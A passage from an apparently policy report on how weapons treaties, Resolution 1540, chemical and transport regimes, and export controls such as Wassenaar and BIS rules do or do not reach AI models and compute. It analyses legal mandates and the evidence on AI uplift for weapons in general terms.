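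The BWC's members reopened the question of verification in December 2022, when they created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. The group covers seven subjects, including aid to poorer members, scientific advice and verification. It decides by consensus, so any member can block the result.

Even if the existing working group succeeded completely, it would not produce an inspectorate. The draft report of October 2025 proposed a second working group, which would provisionally meet for 20 days a year to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures". It would consider site visits, compulsory declarations, and whether to found a new organisation. Its recommendations would go to the members' review conference after next, expected in 2032 according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The existing group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador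 Frederico Meyer, has suggested finding ways for the 2027 conference to put some of the decisions into effect immediately.

The October 2025 draft would also have raised the support unit's staff to seven. CBW Events (2026) reports that in February 2026 delegates agreed on the paragraph about enlarging the unit but left the numbers blank until they knew what it would have to do.

The mood among the BWC's members has often been poor. Their annual meeting in December 2025 was scheduled for three days but ended on the first. The members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, as the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records.

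The August 2026 session started badly but improved. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, including nearly all the points that the second working group would discuss under verification. That figure overstates how firm the agreement is, because no state has to stand by a paragraph it has accepted until all states accept the whole document.

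The hardest questions are still unsettled. Delegates disagree about where the new bodies would need consensus to act. The United States has queried the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. States also disagree about transfer controls, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains. Some want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help someone make a weapon.

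Progress on such matters is slow. At the closing meeting, delegates could not agree on whether an advisory group "may", "should" or "will" report on the help that members give each other, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he was optimistic but warned that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events reports that some individual delegates are already wondering whether to move the work to another forum, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

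The working group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. When it opened, states had agreed on most of the wording of a plan to keep discussing verification, and no international body had general authority to inspect for biological weapons.

### Terrorists and smugglers

All three systems depend on governments. In October 2003 officials in Italy searched a German-owned ship bound for Libya and found parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts for a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, with middlemen in several countries. The IAEA could question Libya about its programme, but it had no authority over the middlemen, and Malaysia had no export-control law that covered the parts.

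The Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter to bind every state, including those outside the weapons treaties. States must not help any *non-state actor*, meaning a person or group acting without a state's lawful authority, to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must make it a crime for non-state actors to acquire or use these weapons. They must also track related materials, guard them, and control their export. Malaysia, for example, passed a law on strategic trade in 2010.

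Resolution 1540 is a good model for adding a new rule without disturbing the old ones. One paragraph provides that nothing in the resolution changes states' obligations under the three treaties or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW. So if a chemical plant is already subject to OPCW inspection, the resolution adds a duty to guard against theft and leaves the inspections unchanged.

The resolution is weak on inspection and enforcement. A Security Council committee, with a small group of experts, reads states' reports, records which laws they have passed, and puts states that want help in touch with those that offer it, but it has no inspectors. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining them, so a government that has a law but no customs officers to apply it may look much like one that enforces its controls. This matters more for biological materials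 than for the others, because no other body checks how states control them.

### Trade, pollution and waste

Governments also regulate many chemicals that harm people and the environment but are unlikely to be used as weapons. Three environmental treaties divide this work largely by stage of a chemical's life cycle. The Rotterdam Convention (1998) covers trade by giving importing countries the chance to refuse a listed chemical before it crosses the border. The Stockholm Convention (2001) bans or restricts making and using persistent pollutants, which stay in the environment for years and build up in living things. The Basel Convention (1989) covers hazardous waste, which exporters may not ship without the receiving country's written consent.

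The insecticide DDT comes under the Rotterdam, Stockholm and Basel conventions. The Rotterdam Convention lets countries accept or refuse imports of it. The Stockholm Convention allows its use only against insects that carry disease, such as malaria mosquitoes, and only in line with the WHO's advice. The Basel Convention applies when an owner wants to send old, leaking stocks abroad for destruction.

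These boundaries are fairly clear because the treaties state them. The Rotterdam Convention excludes waste, radioactive materials and chemical weapons. The Basel Convention excludes radioactive waste that other international systems already control. The Stockholm Convention requires its members to work with the Basel bodies to decide how thoroughly a pollutant must be destroyed and how low its concentration in waste must be for the special rules not to apply.

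The three treaties began with separate secretariats, but they have shared an executive secretary since 2011 and began sharing most of their staff soon afterwards. The staff work mainly in Geneva, and the UN's food agency handles part of the Rotterdam work from Rome. The members now hold their conferences back to back. These arrangements have reduced duplication, since one team can train a country's officials in all three sets of rules. But each treaty still has its own members and makes its own decisions, and the shared staff cannot fill gaps that the members leave. The United States has signed all three treaties but has not ratified any of them.

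The secretariat also cannot overrule a veto. The Rotterdam Convention's scientific committee has recommended listing chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, since the mid-2000s. Listing would give importing countries information about chrysotile and the right to refuse it, but would not ban the trade. Because listing requires consensus, a few governments have been able to block it at successive conferences, most recently in 2025.

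The worst failure came at the boundary between the waste treaty and the rules for ships. The Basel Convention excludes waste from a ship's normal operations because another treaty, MARPOL, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) administers, already covers it. In 2006 the oil trader Trafigura washed dirty petrol with caustic soda on board a tanker, the *Probo Koala*, then tried to unload the residue in Amsterdam as ordinary ship's waste. The port's waste company found it much fouler than expected and asked for far more money, so Trafigura had it pumped back on board. That August a local contractor dumped it around Abidjan, in Ivory Coast.

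Ivorian authorities attributed at least fifteen deaths to the waste, and about 100,000 people sought medical help. Trafigura denied that the waste could have caused deaths or serious injuries. In 2010, a Dutch court fined the company a million euros for illegally exporting the waste and concealing how dangerous it was. Whether the residue came under the ship rules or the waste rules depended on whether washing petrol at sea was a normal operation of a ship, which neither treaty specified. The IMO's members addressed this gap by banning such processing on board during voyages, starting in 2014.

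### Dangerous cargo

A committee of experts under the UN's Economic and Social Council writes model regulations for transporting dangerous goods. The committee sorts these goods into nine classes, such as explosives, flammable liquids and radioactive material, and gives each substance a UN number that determines its packaging and labels. The regulations are recommendations, which other bodies turn into binding rules. The IMO does this for ships, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for aircraft, and governments and regional agreements for road and rail. National authorities enforce the rules.

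The committee relies on the IAEA for recommendations on radioactive cargo. The Economic and Social Council asked the IAEA to draft them in 1959, and the agency has written them ever since. The committee copies them into the model regulations, and the IMO and ICAO adopt them from there. The IAEA thus supplies the knowledge of radiation, the committee keeps the whole system consistent, and the IMO and ICAO apply the rules to ships and aircraft, which they understand.

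Some substances belong to two classes. Uranium hexafluoride, which is used to make reactor fuel, is radioactive and also reacts with water to form a highly corrosive acid. Under the regulations, radioactivity normally takes precedence as the main hazard, and the package must also carry a label for the other hazard. This is sensible because the second hazard may be the greater danger. When the freighter *Mont Louis* sank off Belgium in 1984 with thirty full cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the public worried about radiation, but the acid was a greater danger to the salvage crews who recovered the cylinders.

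The system cannot check that the sender has told the truth, or knows it. For about a decade until 2015, a US Army laboratory in Utah sent out anthrax samples that its staff believed they had killed with radiation. Some were alive, and the laboratory had sent samples from the suspect batches to nearly 200 other laboratories in the United States and abroad. The transport rules had no gap or overlap, but the carriers handled the parcels according to labels that were wrong.

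### Poisons made by living things

Of all these systems, the transport rules divide materials most clearly, because one committee classifies everything and has a rule for whatever fits two classes. Dividing responsibility by type of material works nearly as well when a substance has one obvious type, but less well for toxins, which fit two types because they are poisonous chemicals that living things produce. Ricin, for example, comes from the castor bean, and saxitoxin comes from microscopic algae that contaminate shellfish.

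The BWC covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes synthetic copies. Twenty years later, the CWC listed ricin and saxitoxin on Schedule 1. The two treaties do not conflict, since both forbid using the toxins as weapons and the CWC expressly preserves states' duties under the BWC. The overlap is helpful because the OPCW can inspect a plant that makes ricin, which nobody could do under the BWC alone.

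It did cause trouble for public-health laboratories, which use tiny amounts of saxitoxin to test shellfish, sometimes urgently. Under the CWC's rules for Schedule 1, a government had to give 30 days' notice before any of it crossed a border. By 1999 the members had agreed that notice at the time of transfer is enough for up to 5 milligrams sent for medical or diagnostic purposes. The change did not reduce the security the treaty provides. It came about because the members of a single organisation had the power to change their own rule.

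The more worrying toxins are those that only one of the systems, or neither, lists by name. Botulinum toxin is more poisonous than ricin, but it is not on any CWC schedule, and doctors use it widely. Both treaties ban it as a weapon, so their mandates overlap. But there is a gap in routine inspection, because no state has to declare a plant to the OPCW merely for making botulinum toxin, and the BWC has no inspectors.

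Both treaties that cover ricin bind only states. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had ordered thousands of castor beans over the internet and made ricin in his flat. A court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years for offences that included making a biological weapon. The amount was far too small to require a declaration to the OPCW, and international inspectors had no reason to visit. The case depended on German criminal law of the kind that Resolution 1540 requires every state to have.

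### Syria in 2013

When Syria's government asked the UN in March 2013 to investigate an alleged chemical attack near Aleppo, no single body had both the authority and the inspectors to do it. Syria had not joined the CWC, so the OPCW could not investigate there on its own authority. The WHO knew how to examine victims, but its mandate was limited to health. The General Assembly and the Security Council had empowered the UN Secretary-General in the 1980s to investigate alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons anywhere, but he had no standing team of inspectors.

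Together, the UN, the OPCW and the WHO had what the mission needed. The Secretary-General gave it a mandate and appointed a Swedish scientist, Åke Sellström, to lead it. The OPCW supplied inspectors and access to its network of laboratories. Its treaty requires it to provide these resources if the Secretary-General requests them and the state concerned is not a member. The WHO supplied medical specialists. Earlier agreements between the UN and the two organisations had settled much of how they would work together.

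The team was in Damascus on 21 August when rockets hit the suburb of Ghouta and killed hundreds of people. Within days its members were collecting soil and rocket fragments, examining survivors and taking blood samples. On 16 September they reported "clear and convincing evidence" that the rockets had contained sarin.

By then the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria was joining the CWC. The treaty's normal procedures were too slow for a civil war. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a faster timetable and gave inspectors access to sites that other members named. The Security Council made this binding the same night in Resolution 2118. The OPCW and the UN then formed a joint mission, in which OPCW staff verified the weapons and equipment and UN staff handled security, logistics and dealings with the parties to the war.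 By late June 2014 ships had removed the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria had declared.

In 2014 Syria also declared a ricin production plant to the OPCW, which it could do because ricin is on the chemical schedules. Syria has signed the BWC but never ratified it, as the BWC members' report of December 2025 notes, so without the overlap between the chemical and biological treaties it would have had no duty to declare the plant to anyone.

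Sellström's mandate left one gap because it covered whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. In 2015, after further attacks with chlorine, the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW body to identify those responsible. The body blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

The CWC's members then turned to their own treaty, voting 82 to 24 in June 2018 to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that this went beyond the treaty and intruded on the Security Council's role. The majority relied on the conference's general power to oversee the treaty and promote its purpose. The WHO's members had made a similar argument about nuclear weapons and lost, but the CWC's members had a better case because chemical weapons are the OPCW's whole subject and it already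 had the power to investigate their use. In 2020 the OPCW's new team attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force, and the following year the members suspended Syria's right to vote.

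## Whether weapons treaties reach an AI model that helps make a weapon

In 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW a new task by voting that their treaty already allowed it. They and the members of other weapons treaties might do the same for AI, but only as far as each treaty's wording allows. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model, and a small group in another country uses a copy to help make a nerve agent. The group has committed a crime that the treaty obliges governments to punish. It is much less certain that the company broke any rule by publishing the weights, or that its government did by letting it publish them.

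### Nerve agents and the ban on assistance

An AI model that helps make a chemical weapon is not itself a chemical weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's definition covers toxic chemicals and their ingredients, munitions that release them, and equipment "specifically designed" for use with those munitions. Software for steering a drone that sprays nerve agent might conceivably count as equipment, but a general-purpose model would not.

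The definition covers any poison that a model might invent, because it depends on the chemical's intended use. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also make and that is not on any of the treaty's schedules. Russia denies killing him. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, who then led the organisation, said that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin or method of production. By the same reasoning, a nerve agent newly designed by a model is illegal as soon as somebody makes it as a weapon. But the test applies to chemicals, so it does not cover a file of formulas.

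The best argument that the treaty covers AI models is based on its ban on assistance. Members must never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. "In any way" is broad enough to include information, and "anyone" includes a terrorist. A government chemist who coached terrorists through making a chemical weapon would be assisting them, and it is hard to see why a government's model that did the same would be different. Article VII requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids to states, and to make it a crime. So every member should already have a law it can use to prosecute a company that knowingly helps someone make a chemical weapon, whether through an employee or a model.

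The best counterargument is that "assist" normally implies knowing what one is helping with. A company that releases a model publicly does not know that the group exists. Chemistry textbooks also help poisoners, but governments do not treat publishing one as a breach. Article XI of the treaty also protects the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. India (2026) cited that article when the OPCW's Executive Council discussed AI in March. Many developing countries would probably resist a reading of "assist" that let richer ones withhold general-purpose software.

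Both arguments seem right, but about different cases. A developer assists a user if it learns that he is making a weapon and keeps answering his questions, but not if it only publishes an ordinary model with ordinary precautions. The hard case is a company that publishes a model without safeguards after its own tests show that the model gives serious help with weapons. The treaty does not define "assist", so members could agree that it includes this sort of recklessness, but the text alone does not require them to.

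Even then, international law would not normally treat the private company's acts as the government's. The government's own breach would be having no adequate law, or ignoring the one it had. Article VII requires "the necessary measures" to carry out the treaty. In the same speech, Arias read that phrase broadly, saying it included the capacity to conduct national investigations of alleged chemical attacks, which the article does not mention. If the necessary measures include forensic laboratories, members could also decide that they include checks on who uses software for planning chemical syntheses.

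### Germs and the duty to prevent

The BWC has a narrower ban on assistance. It forbids members to transfer biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance covers only help to states, groups of states and international organisations. Read literally, that ban does not cover helping a terrorist. Members have largely closed this gap at their review conferences, where they agreed by consensus that the article covers recipients at every level, including those below the state. They also agreed that the treaty's basic prohibition applies to all relevant scientific developments, in the life sciences and in other fields. Agreed readings like these, which the WHO could not show in 1996, make it hard to argue that a treaty from 1972 has nothing to do with AI.

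The Biological Weapons Convention does not ban AI models. Besides germs and toxins, it bans only weapons, equipment or means of delivery "designed to use" them for hostile purposes. A model that designs proteins for drug companies does not fit that description, even if somebody could misuse it.

The stronger argument comes from Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires each member to "prohibit and prevent" the development and production of biological weapons within its territory or control. Prevention requires more than punishment afterwards. In Bosnia's 2007 case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice interpreted a similar duty under the Genocide Convention. It held that a state must use all the means reasonably available to it once it knows, or should normally know, of a serious risk. If the same standard applied to biological weapons, a government could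 not ignore good evidence that a model sold in its country would help someone start an epidemic.

But the judges warned that duties to prevent differ from one treaty to another, and Article IV lets each government choose its own measures. A government that locked up dangerous cultures and required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers could claim, with some justification, that it had met its duty without regulating AI models. Article IV also concerns weapons made within the state's own territory or control, and the group in the example is abroad. Because the BWC has no inspection body, a government's interpretation of its own duty usually stands unless other members challenge it diplomatically.

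### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also bans assistance, but it applies mostly to governments. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states must not "in any way" assist a state without nuclear weapons to make them. The United States would breach this rule if it gave such a state a model trained on bomb design. The rule would not apply if a terrorist group obtained the model, because the group is not a state. Nor does it bind Canada or the United Arab Emirates, where companies also build models, because neither is one of the five.

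The treaty's inspections are even narrower, because they apply only to nuclear material. Under a separate clause, exporters must require inspections of the material their equipment will process, but only if the equipment was "especially designed or prepared" for that work. Chips and general-purpose models do not qualify.

There are two better arguments for involving the IAEA. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol must declare certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when it uses no nuclear material. A government might therefore have to declare a project to train a model that improves uranium enrichment, although the protocol excludes theoretical and basic research. The IAEA's own statute, which is older and broader than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also lets the agency, at a state's request, apply safeguards to "any of that State's activities in the field of atomic energy".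 A government could invite the IAEA to check how a nuclear laboratory uses its specialised models, and no treaty would need to be amended.

Neither argument covers a general-purpose model trained on some nuclear physics. Training it is not an activity in the field of atomic energy, and a declaration about enrichment research would not give inspectors a right to inspect its weights. But a bomb-maker still needs uranium or plutonium, which the IAEA can count, so the lack of authority over models is less alarming for nuclear weapons than for biological ones.

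### When a model counts as "related materials"

Resolution 1540 looks more promising because it requires every state to control materials "related" to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and defines these materials to include technology. Model weights that could help somebody design a weapon are easy to describe as technology. The resolution also binds Egypt and North Korea, which have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

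The difficulty is that the definition also requires technology to be covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement, or to be on a national control list. A government must therefore control a model it lists, but it can say it has no such duty for a model it hasn't listed. The resolution does not specify whose national list matters, so a US listing could arguably create a duty for Brazil, but few governments would accept that another country can add to their obligations.

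Listing AI models for export control would also have the least effect on the ones that are hardest to control, those with published weights. The Australia Group, an export-control arrangement for chemical and biological goods, exempts public-domain information from its technology controls. A company that publishes its model's weights might therefore avoid a rule that applies to a competitor that sends its weights privately to one foreign customer.

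Another paragraph of the resolution avoids the problem of lists by requiring states to prohibit anyone from assisting a non-state actor's attempt to make these weapons. It would cover a developer who deliberately helped a terrorist make any of the three kinds of weapon. Like the chemical convention, however, it doesn't specify how careless a developer must be for that to count as assistance.

### How much help models give

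A government's duty to act on a risk depends partly on what it ought to know about that risk, so the evidence has legal as well as practical importance. The best experiment so far is a randomised trial, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of ordinary virology laboratory tasks. One group could use leading AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

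The two groups were roughly equal in size, and four people succeeded in one against five in the other. The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks, though that could also be chance. No comparable trial of 2026 models had come to light by October 2026, and models have improved a great deal since this trial.

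For newer models, the main evidence comes from *system cards*, the reports developers publish with a release. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's February card for GPT-5.3-Codex puts that model in the company's "High" category for biology, which is meant for models that might give a novice meaningful help with a known threat.

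These statements are consistent with the trial, because Mythos 5 is a later model and a well-resourced team already has the hands-on skill that the novices lacked. But a system card is a developer's judgement of its own product, usually based on written tests and expert opinion, and a developer may put a model in a high category as a precaution. Nobody has shown in a laboratory how much the 2026 models help.

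The evidence on chemistry is more limited. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a group of its scientific advisers, cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model. The adapted model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. Those predictions may be wrong, and someone would still have to make the molecules before they could be used in a weapon.

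The advisers worry more about software that plans a synthesis when it is combined with laboratories that customers operate over the internet. In principle, a customer could then have a molecule made without handling the ingredients or the equipment. Governments and inspectors who watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity. The advisers note that automated laboratories are still found mainly in advanced research.

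Some officials are more definite. The Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats* reports that the American official Cassandra Simmons-Brown told the conference that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry and other technologies were rapidly lowering the barriers to chemical weapons. It gives no evidence for her claim. The public information is enough to alert governments that they should look into the risk, but it would not prove that any particular published model had helped anyone.

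### Using AI and regulating it

The OPCW has done more about AI than the other weapons bodies, and its treaty clearly allows most of that work. Its members must review scientific developments that could affect the treaty, with help from an advisory board, and the organisation must consider using new technology in its inspections. These provisions let the OPCW study and buy AI without relying on implied powers, but they don't cover regulating other people's AI.

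The work began in earnest in April 2024 with a meeting of experts, some from IBM and Google DeepMind, according to AiXist (2025), a group that campaigns on AI and catastrophic risk. That October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat for 190 people from governments, industry and universities. A temporary working group of fifteen experts from fourteen countries followed in 2025. The European Union and the United States paid for its activities and China hosted one of its three meetings, a level of agreement that is unusual on AI.

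The group's March 2026 report makes sixteen recommendations, half of them about the OPCW's own tools and staff. The advisers want software that reads and translates the declarations governments submit, with a person checking the results. They also want simulated factories for training inspectors, a secure chatbot cut off from the internet, and help identifying chemicals from laboratory data.

The advisers also suggest using AI to search for unknown chemicals that resemble existing weapons, and for ways of making weapons that avoid the listed ingredients. This could help members update the schedules before an attack rather than after one. But the results could also help someone make a weapon, so the OPCW would have to guard them very carefully.

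Three recommendations deal more directly with misuse by others. The OPCW should keep a list of companies that offer AI for planning syntheses, paying most attention to products that anybody can use without an identity check. It should build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals. It should also draw up warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities could look for. The report also discusses stronger steps that companies might take, including verifying users, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals and testing models before release. But the recommendation on companies is only to "raise awareness" and "promote", and a company could ignore a letter from the OPCW.

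The advisers deliberately stayed out of the legal argument. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) describes the group's approach as purely scientific and leaves political considerations to the Director-General and the members. Arias told the Executive Council in March that the advisory board still had to adopt the report and that he would then have to endorse it. The European Union (2026) welcomed the work on risks and opportunities. India "took note" of the recommendations, a diplomatic phrase that does not commit it to anything.

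Later events in 2026 were also mainly about using AI. In September China held a four-day workshop in Hangzhou on AI and chemical safety, with nearly 50 participants from 31 countries. Its theme was trustworthy AI. Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) quotes Chinese vice-minister Xie Yuansheng offering to help develop AI "public goods" for the prohibition of chemical weapons and to help poorer countries catch up.

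When Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias in July, opened the annual conference in November, the OPCW was short of money. According to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), she told members that about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget, remained unpaid. She had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December while they reviewed their plans for 2027. Whatever its mandate allows, the OPCW will struggle to hire the data scientists its advisers recommend while it is this short of money.

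The BWC has no scientific advisory board, although its members agreed in 2022 to work towards a system for reviewing science. Scientific academies, not the treaty's members, have tried out what such a body could do. In February 2024 IAP, a network of academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to conduct a trial review of AI. The experts concluded that AI's effects on biology needed continuous review. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. Members would still need to agree on what the system could examine.

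The IAEA has likewise treated AI mostly as a tool and a source of demand for nuclear power. It has developed software to help inspectors review surveillance footage, and in December 2025 it held a symposium in Vienna on the use of AI in nuclear plants and of nuclear power in data centres. An agency can become very good at using AI without gaining any authority over the companies that build it.

### What members could decide without a new treaty

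Reinterpreting these treaties is up to their members, as the staff recognize. Arias told the Council in March that the secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative" on alleged chemical attacks in Sudan. He added that the 2018 decision created a system for identifying attackers only in Syria, and that members would have to decide case by case whether to set one up elsewhere. A secretariat this cautious about actual chemical weapons will not start giving orders to software companies on the basis of a clause that might allow it.

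Members have more room. The table sets out what they could do about models and what each step would require.

| Step | Legal basis | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecute a developer that knowingly helps a weapon-maker | Chemical convention, Articles I and VII; Resolution 1540 | National laws that clearly cover help given through a model |
| Track AI chemistry tools and share warning signs of misuse | The OPCW's duty to review science | Money and staff |
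| Have governments report their rules on chemistry models | Article VII, which already makes members report the measures they take | A decision by the OPCW's members |
| Treat reckless release of a dangerous model as something governments must prevent | Chemical convention, Article VII; biological convention, Article IV | Broad agreement among members on that reading |
| Make a developer submit to routine inspection, hand over weights or test a model | None in these treaties | A new mandate |

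The fourth row is the broadest reasonable interpretation of the treaties. It would put a duty on governments and let them choose how to meet it, perhaps by requiring the user checks that the OPCW's advisers describe. Members could consider it at the BWC's review conference in 2027 and the chemical convention's in 2028. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* already asks for the 2028 conference to help update verification in light of new technology. In November, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* went further in describing the risk, warning that AI could "change the nature and prevalence of the threat". Neither statement proposes a rule for models.

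The last row has one exception, because a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention could go to a data centre. If one government had good reason to think another was using a model there to develop nerve agents, it could ask the OPCW to send inspectors. The inspectors would look for evidence of a weapons programme, but would have no right to judge whether the model was safe for the public.

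Turning that exceptional visit into routine oversight would require amending the treaty. Members added Novichoks to the schedules through a simpler procedure, but that procedure is for technical changes to the annexes, and a list of chemicals cannot sensibly include software. A majority of all members must vote for an amendment to the main text at a special conference, and it fails if any member votes against it.

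## Which bodies cover compute and model weights

The weapons treaties give nobody routine access to chips or models, so they don't provide authority over compute and model weights, the first two rows of the coverage grid. Authority over compute comes mostly from governments that license exports. These governments control AI chips strictly, but for their own security, and they share little of what they learn with any international body. Far fewer rules cover model weights, and almost none apply once a developer has published them.

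### Following a chip

Suppose an American company designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a data centre in Malaysia buys 10,000 of them to rent to AI developers.

| Stage | Who has authority | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The United States, through rules about whose designs a factory may make | National |
| Fabrication | Taiwan; the United States; the Netherlands, which licenses the export of the most advanced chipmaking machines | National |
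| Export | The United States and other licensing governments, which agree on some lists of goods in the Wassenaar Arrangement | National, with an informal arrangement behind it |
| Data centre | Malaysia; the United States, through conditions on who may use the chips | National |
| Training run | The developer's own government; the European Commission, if the developer sells the model in the EU | National or supranational |

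The American authority is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. US export rules also cover many foreign-made chips whose makers used American technology, so BIS can restrict a factory in Taiwan.

BIS tightened its rules at nearly every stage in November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that factories must presume certain chips from their most advanced production lines are controlled AI chips. If the designer is from China or one of many other listed countries, the factory can now generally overcome that presumption only if the designer has approved or authorised status under the American rules.

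Exporting finished chips to about 40 countries already required a licence, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries, as long as BIS gets a monthly report listing the parties, the product, its performance and the number shipped. An international register of compute would need similar information, but these reports go only to the US government.

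Under the rule, suppliers also need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to chips with a combined *total processing performance* (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays the same figure of 750 chips for Nvidia's H100 and H200.

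This closes the loophole that let companies rent chips abroad when they could not buy them. A data centre that starts renting to a Chinese company years after it bought its chips may need a new licence for them. BIS has no inspectors stationed in Malaysian data centres, so it relies on sellers to question their customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use if the data centre cannot or will not describe its own customer checks.

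Malaysia has more direct power because the building is on its territory. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

A government can also loosen its export controls unilaterally. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of US licence applications to sell H200-class chips to China. An AI agreement that relied on American export controls to limit compute would depend on a policy that the United States both tightened and loosened within a year.

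### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments that license exports try to agree on what needs a licence, and their main forum for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement. It began in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War committee through which Western countries kept strategic technology from the Soviet Union. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China or Taiwan.

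Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep two lists, one of weapons and one of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. All 42 members must agree to add an item, and exporters then apply to their own national licensing offices. The arrangement's founding document makes the decision on any transfer "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members tell one another about certain sales to non-members and about licences they have refused, but there are no inspections, and the small secretariat in Vienna cannot overrule a member's decision.

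The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves export licensing decisions to its members. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, from the Dutch company ASML. The machine was on the arrangement's control list, and the US government campaigned against the sale, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026). Members cannot block each other's licences, so the United States could only lobby. The Dutch government withheld the licence, but granting it would have broken no rule of the arrangement.

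The need for consensus has also made the list slow to cover AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to the entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic materials, but none for AI chips. The European Commission has cited reports that Russia was blocking controls on emerging technologies, and some EU governments had wanted those controls for years.

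The EU now adds export controls without waiting for consensus. In May 2025 its member states confirmed that they had accepted further commitments outside the consensus, and in September the Commission used these to add quantum computers and very fast chips to the EU's own list. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes a second round in November 2026. The EU already controlled chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. It now also controls data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, as well as more chipmaking equipment. National offices still issue the licences.

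A body that decides by consensus can still keep up with technology if its members mostly want the same thing. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods and does not include Russia, decides by consensus. It recently extended its control on DNA-making machines from those that make chains of more than 1,500 bases to those that make chains of more than 500. Agreement is likely to be harder in any body that has to include the United States, China and Russia.

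China has never applied to join Wassenaar, according to a diplomat quoted in The Star. It held five rounds of talks with the members, the last in 2008, and it bases some of its own controls on their list. But any member could veto an application from China, and Chinese officials accuse "certain countries" of trying to turn the export-control groups into a new COCOM. Wassenaar has a mandate to list chips, but it cannot enforce the list, and China, one of the two countries that matter most, is not a member. The members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026.

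### Pax Silica and trade law

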